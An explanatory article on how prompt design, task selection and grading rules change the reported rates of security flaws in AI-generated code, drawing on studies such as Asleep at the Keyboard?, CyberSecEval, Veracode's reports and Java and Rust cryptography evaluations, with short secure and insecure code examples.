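# How prompt design and grading rules affect measured security flaws in AI-generated code

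## What a study of AI code security measures

Large language models now write a large share of new software, and since 2021 researchers have tried to measure how often that code is insecure. These studies usually report the percentage of model-written programs that contained a security flaw.

The published percentages vary widely. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) reports 12.1%, *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an average of 55.8% across seven models, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* finds that models fail about 44% of the tasks.

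These figures can all be right because the studies measured different things. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for published files in which a developer had left a comment crediting ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or one of two smaller tools. They ran a scanner over the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, and 861 of 7,117 (12%) contained at least one flaw that the scanner could recognise. Those files did whatever their owners needed, and many presumably had no reason to handle a password or a database. *Broken by Default* instead gave every model the same 500 prompts and checked the resulting code with formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to determine what a program can do. The flaw rate reached 87% on the prompts about integer arithmetic.

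### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Most of these studies count flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, quotes definitions of a vulnerability from the US standards institute NIST, including a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". A weakness is thus a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is a case of it that an attacker could use.

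Each type of weakness has a CWE number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection and CWE-79 for cross-site scripting. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a known flaw in a particular product gets a different identifier, a CVE number. Code that a model has just written has no CVE numbers, so researchers sort its flaws by CWE.

SQL injection makes a good example because the insecure and the secure version differ by a few characters. Both of these lines of Python look up a user by e-mail address:

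```python
# the program joins the address into the query text
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# the program passes the address as a parameter
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

In the first line, the address becomes part of the command. If a visitor's input contains a quotation mark, the database may read the rest as instructions. The second line is a parameterised query. It passes the address to the database library separately, and the library treats it as data whatever characters it contains.

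A scanner can flag the first line from its form alone, but whether anyone could attack it depends on where the address comes from. If the address comes from a web form, an attacker probably could. If the program takes it from a fixed list that no outsider can change, the weakness is still there but nobody can reach it. Counting flagged patterns can therefore give a different total from counting demonstrated attacks on the same code, and papers often use "vulnerable" for both.

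### From tasks to a percentage

Researchers choose tasks, write prompts, draw several outputs for each prompt, discard the unusable ones, grade the rest and compute a rate. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues did the most to set this pattern with *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, then in technical preview. They obtained 1,689 programs from 89 tasks (which they call scenarios) and judged about 40% of the programs insecure.

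**Choosing the tasks.** Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They dropped seven, mostly because their scanner could not detect the weakness or because judging it would require seeing more than one file. They prepared three scenarios for each of the remaining 18, for a total of 54. By their tables, 28 of these came from the examples that accompany the scanner, nine came from MITRE's entries, and the team wrote the other 17. Using the scanner's examples guaranteed that the scanner had a rule for the flaw, but it also tied the tasks to what the scanner was good at detecting. Another 17 scenarios were versions of a single SQL task, and the last 18 covered hardware weaknesses in Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

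They designed every scenario so that a naive but working answer could contain the weakness. This design makes sense because the tasks in general coding tests such as HumanEval are too simple to provoke security mistakes, and nearly 100% of the answers come out secure, as Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. But the 40% is therefore a rate for tasks where the weakness was a known risk, and it gives little indication of how often such tasks arise in ordinary work.

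Each prompt was an unfinished program with some imports, sometimes a function or two, and a comment describing what should come next. The prompt itself never contained the weakness, so whether the finished program had it depended on Copilot's completion. Several prompts asked for the job to be done safely, while others didn't mention security. Asking for safety did not guarantee it. When one prompt requested C code to list a directory "safely", all 21 valid answers were open to command injection.

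**Sampling the outputs.** A language model can give a different answer each time, so one output per prompt reveals little. Pearce and colleagues requested only 25 suggestions per scenario because a person had to ask for them by hand in the editor. Automation has since removed that limit. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 outputs for each of 119 tasks from each of 32 models, or 380,800 programs.

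Pearce and colleagues discarded duplicate programs and any that would not compile or parse after a script had repaired trivial faults such as a missing brace. At 25 suggestions each, the 89 scenarios could have produced 2,225 programs, but about a quarter of these never reached grading. The losses varied by scenario. One scenario about unpacking archives was left with seven programs, all insecure, and one Verilog scenario was left with none.

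**Grading the rest.** The grader can be any of several things:

- A static analyser compares the source code with rules for known insecure patterns, without running it.
- An exploit test runs the program on hostile input and checks whether the attack works.
- A model judge is a language model that reads the code and gives a verdict.
- A human reviewer does the same by hand.
- A formal verifier tries to prove that a given error cannot occur, or to find a case in which it does.

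Pearce and colleagues used GitHub's static analyser, CodeQL, to mark 57 of the scenarios and marked the other 32 by hand. These included all 18 Verilog scenarios, because CodeQL does not support Verilog. The other 14 depended on context, such as what counts as a dangerous file to upload. According to their tables, the hand-marked scenarios account for 468 of the 1,689 programs.

Their grading rules were narrow and mostly favoured Copilot. They checked each program only for the weakness that its scenario targeted, so a login function that was safe from SQL injection passed even if it stored passwords badly. A suggestion that built a dangerous query but ended before sending it to the database also passed. If the code called a function that did not exist, they assumed that the function would be safe. They did not test whether a program worked as intended. They counted weaknesses, as defined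 above, and did not assess whether these could be exploited, reasoning that this depends on assumptions about the attacker.

The tables in Pearce and colleagues' paper add up to 685 insecure programs out of 1,689, or 40.6% (the paper's text gives 40.73%). Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, which a hurried programmer would be most likely to accept, was insecure in a similar share of scenarios, 39.3%.

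The rate varied widely around that average. Among the 54 main scenarios, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were insecure. The rate for Verilog was 28%. In scenarios about null pointers, where C code uses memory without checking that it was granted, 58 of 66 programs were insecure, compared with 12 of 63 in scenarios about cross-site scripting. Choosing different weaknesses from the same list of 25 could therefore have raised or lowered the average considerably. The average also includes the 17 versions of one small SQL task, which account for nearly a quarter of all the programs. Without those and the Verilog programs, the rate is 44%.

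### One task in seventeen versions

Pearce and colleagues used the repeated SQL task to test the effect of prompt wording. The prompt asked Copilot to complete a function that removes an e-mail address from every subscription in a database. They wrote a control version and 16 others, each with a single change from the control, and used CodeQL to check the results for SQL injection.

| Change to the prompt | Insecure programs | Share |
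|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Insecure database function added above | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Misspelled words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| No comment describing the function | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Added note: SQL injection vulnerability fixed | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| Lead author of the study named as the code's author | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 | 40% |
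| "in a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| "delete" in place of "remove" | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Added note: fixed | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Tabs in place of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Database library sqlite3 | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Database login taken from environment variables | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| Database library postgres | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Comment moved inside the function | 6 of 25 | 24% |
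| Well-known Python developer named as the code's author | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 | 0% |

The solid results are at the two extremes. None of the completions was insecure when the file already held a secure database function, and all but one were insecure when it held an insecure function. Pearce and colleagues suggest that existing SQL code, good or bad, is the strongest predictor of what Copilot will write next. This fits how such a model works, since it produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, and the neighbouring function provides a pattern to continue.

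The results in the middle of the table call for more caution. Chance could explain a move from six insecure programs to nine or ten in samples of 25, and the authors warn that their samples may not support statistical conclusions. These results are not enough to conclude that asking for security makes code worse, or that a famous name makes it better. Rewording the comment, swapping one verb for another and adding the word "fixed" each coincided with an insecure first suggestion, where the control had a secure one.

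The tables also allow a comparison that the researchers do not dwell on, between the control and the scenario it came from. They made the control by shortening one of their 54 main scenarios, a web page for unsubscribing. The original version produced eight insecure programs out of 12, and the shortened version produced six out of 25. Either could have served as the study's SQL injection task, so the measured rate for that task could have been 67% or 24%.

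### What later studies kept

The 40% figure is out of date as a statement about AI. It describes an August 2021 preview that had no version number, and newer models have long since replaced the model behind that preview. Pearce and colleagues expected this, and archived every output because they doubted that anyone could reproduce them.

Later studies have kept much of the design of *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. A targeted replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code*, followed two years later, in 2023, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted a shortened version of the original in 2025. Dai and colleagues report that grading with CodeQL became common among researchers trying to make models write safer code, and they trace the practice to earlier work. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (July 2026) uses much the same design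 as the original: prompts that invite a flaw, static analysers backed by expert review, and a verdict of secure or vulnerable for each output. A second round added security guidance to the same prompts.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also built each task around a weakness and drew several programs per task, but they changed the grading. They ran each program through functional tests and on an input crafted to trigger the targeted weakness. Among the newest flagship models in their study, the share of attempts that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models may well have improved since Pearce and colleagues reported 40%, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 2026 figures are shares of all attempts, and only working programs could count as insecure, whereas Pearce and colleagues divided by the programs that compiled and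 did not test whether they worked.

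## Choosing the tasks and the flaws to look for

A model can write a security flaw only where the task leaves room for one. There is plenty of room in a function that looks up a user in a database, but almost none in one that sorts a list of numbers. The share of insecure programs in a study is therefore roughly the share of tasks that involve a security decision multiplied by the share of those decisions that the model gets wrong. If a model gets half of them wrong, 12.5% of its programs will be insecure when one task in four involves such a decision, and 50% when every task does.

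Researchers fix the share of risky tasks when they decide where their tasks come from.

### Tasks written from a list of weaknesses

Pearce and colleagues built each task around a listed weakness, so nearly all of their tasks involved a security decision. Two public task sets follow the same approach. Tony and colleagues made LLMSecEval by turning Pearce and colleagues' tasks into plain-language descriptions. Siddiq and Santos made SecurityEval, whose prompts cover 75 types of weakness and come with examples of vulnerable code.

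Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 LLMSecEval prompts to seven AI tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, and asked for Python. The prompts cover 12 weaknesses unevenly, with nine prompts for SQL injection and three for command injection. A plain average over the prompts therefore gives SQL injection three times the weight of command injection, regardless of how often each occurs in real work.

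The choice of weaknesses also affects what a study can find out about severity. Morkonda and colleagues conclude that most of the vulnerabilities in the generated code were of critical or high severity, but almost any flaw that turned up was going to be, because 75 of the 81 prompts target a weakness that they rate in one of those two classes.

LLMSecEval prompts differ in how much help they give, though none names the weakness. One describes a function that takes a file name from the web address, opens that file in an image folder and returns it. A programmer who follows the description literally will write a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder. Gemini wrote the flaw, while IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks such requests. All eight prompts about poorly protected credentials mention that the program should hash the password, which is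 the main defence. Both kinds of prompt count equally in the average.

The grader also limits the choice of weaknesses. CodeQL found no instances of six of the 12 weaknesses, and its rules did not cover three of those six. Morkonda and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for these six instead. These six are the targets of 45 of the 81 prompts, so with CodeQL alone, more than half of the tasks would have produced only passes on the intended weakness. Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping most of the weaknesses that their scanner could not detect, so their study does not cover them.

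### Tasks taken from flagged code

In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (2023), Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta automated the search for risky tasks. They built a scanner with 189 rules for 50 weaknesses in eight programming languages and ran it over a large collection of open-source code. Each place the scanner flagged became a task in one of two forms. In the autocomplete form, the model receives the ten lines before the flagged code and continues from there. In the instruction form, a language model first turns the flagged code and its surroundings into a written request, and the model under test receives only that request. The same scanner then grades the answers.

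Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families produced insecure code in 30% of these tests on average. The tasks have an advantage over invented scenarios because they come from code that programmers wrote for real purposes. But they cover only the places where the scanner flagged a flaw, correctly or not. If the scanner has no rule for a weakness, that weakness cannot become a task or count against a model. The team labelled 50 outputs per language by hand and found that 96% of the scanner's alarms were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure outputs. Adjusting the 30% average for both figures gives an estimate of about 36%.

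Building tasks from flagged code can also distort comparisons between models. Bhatt and colleagues found that models with better coding ability wrote insecure code more often. They measured the quality of an answer with BLEU, a score for how closely one text matches another, and compared each answer with the original code that the scanner had flagged. A model that reproduced this code word for word would get a perfect quality score and fail the security test, so the measurement itself creates at least part of the reported link between ability and insecurity. The team attributes the link to better models learning insecure habits more thoroughly from their training data. That may also be true, but this comparison can't separate the two effects.

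### Ordinary tests, conversations and repositories

General coding tests such as HumanEval are at the other extreme, where nearly every answer is secure. A near-perfect security score on these tests is not evidence that a model handles passwords or databases well.

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from real use. Its source is WildChat, a public archive of conversations with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Of 837,989 conversations, 82,843 contained code written by ChatGPT, and these became the WildCode dataset. Nobody chose these tasks to provoke a flaw. The team concludes that the code was still often insecure, in line with earlier studies that used invented prompts, and that users asked few questions about security.

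WildCode has its own biases. About three quarters of the conversations used versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The researchers also analysed each snippet separately, so a user who requested three versions of one flawed function could add three flawed snippets to the count. Most of the common languages averaged around two or more snippets per conversation, often because users asked for revisions.

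The repository count by Schreiber and Tippe, in which 12.1% of files had a detectable flaw, samples code at a later stage, after a developer had judged each file worth publishing, may have corrected it, and had credited the AI tool in a comment. Developers who credit the tool may differ from those who don't. Many of the files probably had no security role, so while 12.1% describes that collection reasonably well, it is a poor estimate of how often a model mishandles a security decision. If about a quarter of the files contained a security decision, a model that got half of those decisions wrong would produce a similar figure.

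### Veracode's 80 tasks

The security company Veracode has run the same test on successive generations of models since July 2025, and the results show how much the mix of tasks matters. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. Each task is a function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The model fills the gap, and Veracode's static analyser checks the result. The prompt contains no security reminder.

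Veracode picked the four weaknesses by three criteria. They all belong to classes on the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of the main risks in web applications. Each task has at least one secure and one insecure solution, which ruled out weaknesses such as path manipulation, where the right check depends on what the application considers a legitimate path. Veracode's own scanner also had to be accurate enough on each weakness that nobody would need to review its results.

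The table gives the share of secure results. The July 2025 figures come from the first edition of Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report*. The October 2026 figures come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post that examines Veracode's latest update.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 86% | 87% | 87% |
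| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Python | 62% | 63% | 57–64% |
| C# | 55% | 58% | 57–64% |
| JavaScript | 57% | 57% | 57–64% |
| Java | 29% | 30% | 31% |

Code from the models is usually free of two of the flaws and usually contains the other two. The average pass rate is near 50% because Veracode gave each pair 40 tasks, and none of the four flaws has a pass rate close to that average. The July 2026 pass rate would have been about 85% with only the SQL and cryptography tasks, and about 14% with only the other two. If Veracode had replaced log injection with a flaw that is as rare in the models' code as SQL injection, the average would have risen by more than 17 points, compared with a gap of 18 points between the best and worst models in the July 2026 table.

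Veracode's explanation for the split is convincing but incomplete. Passing values to a database as parameters is always the right choice, wherever the values come from, and so is using a modern encryption algorithm. A model can learn to do either every time, although cryptographic tasks vary more than this suggests, as the next section explains. Cross-site scripting and log injection occur when a program puts a user's text into a web page or a log file without neutralising it first. The model sees only one function, but whether a variable holds a user's text may depend on code elsewhere in the application. Veracode also avoided variable names that would make this obvious.

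So in half of the test, the model often lacks the information it needs to make the required decision. The low scores partly measure this lack of context, and a model working inside a full code base might do better or worse. One can still argue that the scores are fair because a careful programmer would neutralise the text anyway.

Veracode tested every language for the same four weaknesses, so differences between languages cannot come from the choice of weakness. In Pearce and colleagues' study, by contrast, the C tasks included memory errors that Python programs rarely have. Java's low rate of secure code in Veracode's tests could still reflect the 20 Java functions that the company wrote. Veracode hypothesizes that much of the public Java code that models learn from is old and insecure.

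Java makes up a quarter of Veracode's tasks but only 17% of the WildCode snippets in the same four languages, while Python makes up 55% of those snippets. Weighting the July 2026 language rates by the WildCode shares would raise their average from 52% to 56%. This change is small compared with the effect of swapping one weakness, though a study that tested only Java would report 30%.

### Veracode's results by model

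The headline pass rate in July 2026 was 56%, but the four weakness rates in the table average 49% and the four language rates average 52%. Every weakness and every language has 20 tasks, so these three figures should be equal if they cover the same group of models. Vonk noticed the same mismatch in October but could not resolve it. The headline rate was then 62%, and the breakdowns averaged 50% and 53%.

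The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different models. The 11 models in the July table average 56.3%, the same as the headline figure. The averages in the breakdowns appear to include older models, since the accompanying graphs show all the models Veracode has tested, with release dates going back to 2023.

| Model | Pass rate | Veracode test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | October 2026 |
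| GPT-6-Sol | 73% | October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | Separate test, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 62% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% | July 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57% | July 2026 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 53% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51% | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51% | July 2026 |
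| Qwen3.7-max | 50% | July 2026 |

The October test covered 18 models, and the weakest scored between 44% and 50%.

If the breakdowns include old models, they are a poor guide to current ones. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that GPT-5.5 passes 50% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passes 60%, several times the 15% in the July breakdown. And if 18 new models lifted an average over more than 100 older ones from 15% to 18%, the new models must have passed about a third of these tasks or more. These results are hard to reconcile with Veracode's July claim that the low scores on cross-site scripting and log injection reflect an architectural limitation of language models. Log injection scores have barely changed, however, and Veracode still describes log injection as a pronounced weakness of GPT-5.6 Sol.

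Small differences in the table mean little because one task is worth 1.25 points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to one or two tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-point gain in Python amounts to three of the 20 Python tasks.

The trend also depends on which models Veracode includes. The best score rose by about one task in a year, from GPT-5 Mini's 72% in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) to 73%, although Veracode's October press release presents 73% as a record that breaks a previous high of 68%. Vonk points out that the rise in the average from 56% to 62% compares 11 models with a different set of 18. Some of that rise may come from which models were in each group.

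### The intended weakness or any weakness

A grader can check a program only for the weakness that the task targets, or for every weakness it can detect. Pearce and colleagues checked only for the targeted weakness, and Veracode likewise designed each task to test one weakness. Bhatt and colleagues failed an answer if their scanner found any known insecure pattern, and Schreiber and Tippe counted any weakness that CodeQL reported.

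Morkonda and colleagues note that answers can contain flaws other than the one a prompt was designed to produce. If the programs and the grader stay the same, checking for every flaw rather than only that one can raise the share of programs counted as insecure but cannot lower it.

Checking for everything is closer to what a user of the code cares about, but the result depends heavily on the length of the programs and the number of rules. Longer programs have more places to go wrong, and more rules produce more false alarms. Suppose a scanner applies 50 rules, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a sound program. If the errors are independent, the scanner will flag about 40% of sound programs at least once. Checking only for the intended weakness avoids most of these problems and lets researchers verify a few rules carefully. But "secure" then means only that the program avoided one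 particular mistake.

Even studies that share this narrow rule can produce very different results. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, which the security company Checkmarx funded. Kabanov gave 200 tasks from two established benchmarks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 24% and 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. The same four models scored between 52% and 68% on Veracode's test.

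Veracode does not check whether the code works, which explains some but not most of the difference. Kabanov found that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly. Even if every broken answer had been free of the flaw, at most 53% of any model's answers could have avoided it. Since the models were the same, the tasks, the prompts and the graders must account for the rest.

### Public tasks and training data

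Models learn from public code and text, and many security tasks are public. Pearce and colleagues took many of their scenarios from published CodeQL and MITRE examples, and LLMSecEval is derived from those scenarios. A recent model may well have seen some of these tasks and discussions of the right answers, so its score may partly reflect memory. This problem is known as contamination.

Contamination can raise or lower the measured rate of flaws, depending on whether the public version of a task comes with the flaw or the fix. Khanmohammadi and colleagues raise the concern that it makes models look better in studies that take their tasks from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions, since models may have trained on similar material. CyberSecEval could have the opposite problem. Its autocomplete tasks are passages from open-source files, and the next lines in the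 original are flawed, so a model that has memorized the file will complete it insecurely. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare the public tasks with similar unpublished ones.

The longer a test stays fixed, the more likely models are to have memorised it, but changing it makes results from different years hard to compare. Veracode has kept its 80 tasks. Scores for log injection have stayed nearly flat, which is some evidence that models have not simply memorised the test, because memorisation should have raised those scores too.

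### Do risky tasks overstate everyday risk?

Khanmohammadi and colleagues object that scenarios written for a study may not represent what programmers ask for. If most requests involve no security decision, the rate of flaws measured on risky tasks will be far higher than the share of insecure programs in daily use. The repository count also suggests this gap, even after allowing for the developers' own corrections.

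The usual defence of testing only security-sensitive tasks is that the tests are meant to isolate the moments when security is at stake. Veracode, for example, asks how often a model chooses the secure or the insecure solution when a task allows both. Harmless tasks would not help answer that question, because they would push every model's score towards 100% and hide the differences between models.

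That reply works well as long as people read the rate as a rate per risky decision, which Veracode itself doesn't always do. In *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal says models fail on nearly half of "tasks where security is needed", which is accurate apart from the uneven mix of weaknesses. But Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) states that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities, and the July report applies the 44% failure rate to half of a company's code base. The 80 tasks cannot support either claim, because Veracode chose them all for their risk. Veracode also sells the scanners it recommends as the remedy, which is a reason to read its broader claims with care.

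However, a per-task flaw rate can make a whole application look safer than it is, because an application contains many security decisions and an attacker may need only one mistake. If a model gets 10% of these decisions wrong and the errors are independent, an application with 20 such decisions has an 88% chance of containing at least one flaw.

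## Cryptography, security APIs and authentication as test tasks

Models pass 87% of Veracode's cryptography tasks, but those tasks test only whether the model chooses a broken or risky algorithm. Studies that check for a wider range of cryptographic mistakes find flaws in 0% to 100% of programs, depending on the task.

Programmers seldom write their own encryption. They use a security API (application programming interface), a set of ready-made functions for jobs such as encrypting a file or opening a secure connection. The programmer still has to supply several settings, and an insecure setting usually causes no error. A program that encrypts a message with a publicly known key will still decrypt it correctly and pass a functional test. To catch the flaw, the grader has to know what each setting should have been.

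### Settings that can be wrong in working code

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, found 20 kinds of misuse in Java programs written by GPT-4. Most of the cryptographic ones involve these settings:

- A key is the secret value that locks and unlocks the data. The usual mistake is to write it into the source code, where anyone who obtains the code can read it. A key can also be too short. For RSA, a method that encrypts with one key and decrypts with another, the recommended minimum is 2,048 bits, but GPT-4 sometimes chose 1,024 or 512.
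- The mode of operation determines how a cipher handles a message longer than one block. In ECB mode, identical blocks of text produce identical blocks of output, so an attacker can see patterns in the data. Java falls back on ECB if the programmer doesn't name a mode.
- A nonce is a number that a program must use only once with the same key. It makes two encryptions of the same message look different. In CBC mode, the corresponding value is the initialisation vector, which must also be unpredictable.
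- A salt is a random value that a program mixes with a password before turning the password into a key or a stored hash. Without a salt, two users with the same password get the same result, and an attacker can work out the results for common passwords in advance.
- The iteration count is the number of times the program repeats that calculation. Repetition slows down an attacker who is trying millions of passwords.
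- A certificate is a signed file with which a server proves its identity. The program has to check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that it names the intended server. A program that skips these checks connects to the right server without trouble, but it will also connect to an impostor.

Both of these pieces of Java set up the derivation of a working 256-bit key from a password:

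```java
// one fixed salt for everybody, 100 iterations
new PBEKeySpec(password, "abcd1234".getBytes(), 100, 256);

// a random salt, 600,000 iterations
byte[] salt = new byte[16];
new SecureRandom().nextBytes(salt);
new PBEKeySpec(password, salt, 600_000, 256);
```

A fixed salt is wrong under any standard, but the grader has to choose a minimum number of iterations. Mousavi and colleagues counted fewer than 1,000 as misuse. Current recommendations for this kind of function run to hundreds of thousands, so a grader that applied them could fail programs that Mousavi and colleagues passed.

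### Twelve Java functions

Mousavi and colleagues wrote 48 tasks, three for each of 16 security functions, and adapted 30 of them from earlier studies of human programmers. In September 2023 they gave GPT-4 each task 30 times without asking for secure code. About 70% of the programs they graded misused an API, including every graded program for 23 of the tasks.

The failure rate was 3% for generating random numbers, 19% for hashing and 100% for ordinary symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The hashing tasks are probably the closest match to Veracode's cryptography tasks, because the main way to fail them is to pick an outdated algorithm such as MD5. The failure rates are also similar, at 19% for the hashing tasks and 13% for Veracode's.

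Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, reused 12 of these functions with newer models, nine for cryptography and three for secure connections. For each of the three wordings per function, they collected 30 programs from GPT-5.5 and 30 from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. This gave 1,080 programs per model with no security instruction in the prompt.

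A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the expected API. One researcher reviewed every valid program by hand for 13 kinds of misuse and compared the verdicts with those of CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java cryptography. Nobody repeated the manual review independently. GPT-5.5 misused an API in 373 of its 1,019 valid programs (36.6%), and Llama did so in 569 of 973 (58.5%).

Misuse rates varied widely between the 12 functions. Every valid Llama program contained a misuse in tasks covering six of them: symmetric encryption, message authentication codes (which detect tampering), key derivation, secure sockets, hostname verification and certificate validation. No valid Llama program contained a misuse in asymmetric encryption or digital signatures. GPT-5.5 also had no misuses in those two functions or in random numbers, but it often had them in key derivation, key storage and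 secure sockets.

Based on the published counts, Llama's misuse rate was between 16% and 25% across the six functions it did not always fail. The choice of functions therefore matters at least as much here as the choice of weaknesses does in Veracode's test.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the worst functions need several security decisions that the task description doesn't mention. To derive a key safely, for example, a program needs a random salt, enough iterations and a password from outside the code. The main mistake listed for asymmetric encryption is a short key.

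The two studies share tasks and criteria, so their results can be roughly compared over time. On these 12 functions, GPT-4's misuse rate was about two thirds, according to Mousavi and colleagues' figures, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.5. More than half of GPT-4's digital-signature programs contained a misuse, but none of GPT-5.5's did. The actual improvement may be larger, because Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off.

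Both studies excluded programs that did not use the expected API. This can lower the measured rate of flaws, because some of the excluded programs were insecure. Mousavi and colleagues dropped two random-number programs because they used Java's basic generator, which is too predictable for cryptography, and four key-derivation programs because they used a plain hash. The exclusion can also raise the rate. About 60% of GPT-4's valid certificate programs did not use the expected interface, and some of them may have relied on Java's built-in certificate check, which is sound. The programs that were counted all contained their own check, and all of those checks were flawed.

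The task format may matter too. Lu and colleagues asked for a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it. Such a program needs a password or key, and the easiest way to make the test run is to hard-code one. Counting this as misuse is reasonable because people paste code without changing it, but the request for a self-contained test program probably caused some of these cases.

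### Security advice in the prompt

Lu and colleagues repeated the tasks with extra text in the prompt. One version added a general instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms and modes. Each of the others added the five most relevant passages that a search tool found in one type of material. The table shows the share of valid programs with a detected misuse.

| Text added to the task | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
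|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| General security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| API documentation | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Secure code examples | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of known misuse patterns | 0.0% | 29.5% |

The general instruction lowered GPT-5.5's rate by 18.9 points and Llama's by only 5.2. The instruction covers algorithms and modes, but not salts, passwords in the code or certificate checks, where Llama made many of its mistakes.

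When the prompt described the misuse patterns, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs with no detected misuse. The descriptions covered the same 13 kinds of misuse that the reviewer was looking for. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 can follow a specific warning, but, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the model would avoid mistakes that are not on the list.

With the descriptions, 94.1% of GPT-5.5's programs were valid, compared with 94.4% without any advice, so discarding more programs doesn't explain the zero either. Llama's valid share fell from 90.1% to 85.1%.

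The 12 functions are a small sample, and 30 programs from one prompt don't count as 30 independent tasks. Lu and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling whole functions and wordings to measure how much the results varied, which produced wide ranges. For GPT-5.5, the misuse descriptions lowered the rate by 14.2 points compared with a search over all the material, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 30.6 points.

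### Encryption in Rust

The main rate reported in another study depends almost entirely on one grading rule. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder to write encryption programs in Rust, a language with a strict compiler, using one of two standard methods, AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305.

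Both methods need a fresh nonce for every message. If a program using GCM reuses a nonce with the same key, an attacker can forge messages and learn how two encrypted messages differ. The Rust compiler checks that a nonce has the right length, but it cannot detect reuse.

The researchers generated 240 programs, ten for each combination of three models, two methods and four prompts, but only 56 compiled. The most common cause of failure was a call to a function that they say does not exist. However, their example, `generate_nonce()`, does exist in the library, and one of the programs that compiled used it. A missing import or an incorrectly written call may explain some of these failures.

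Elsayed and colleagues graded the 56 programs with CodeQL and with their own checker for cryptographic mistakes. CodeQL's only two alarms were false, and both were about the same program. The program created an array of zeros and immediately filled it with random bytes, but CodeQL treated the zeros as a fixed value. CodeQL also missed a real fixed key in another program.

The specialised checker flagged 32 of the 56 programs (57%):

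| Problem | Severity | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe error handling | Medium | 32 |
| Same nonce used for several messages | Critical | 1 |
| Key written into the code | Critical | 1 |
| Weak randomness | High | 0 |
| Deprecated functions | Medium | 0 |

All 32 programs had the error-handling problem, including the two with critical flaws. Without the error-handling rule, the rate would fall from 57% to 3.6%.

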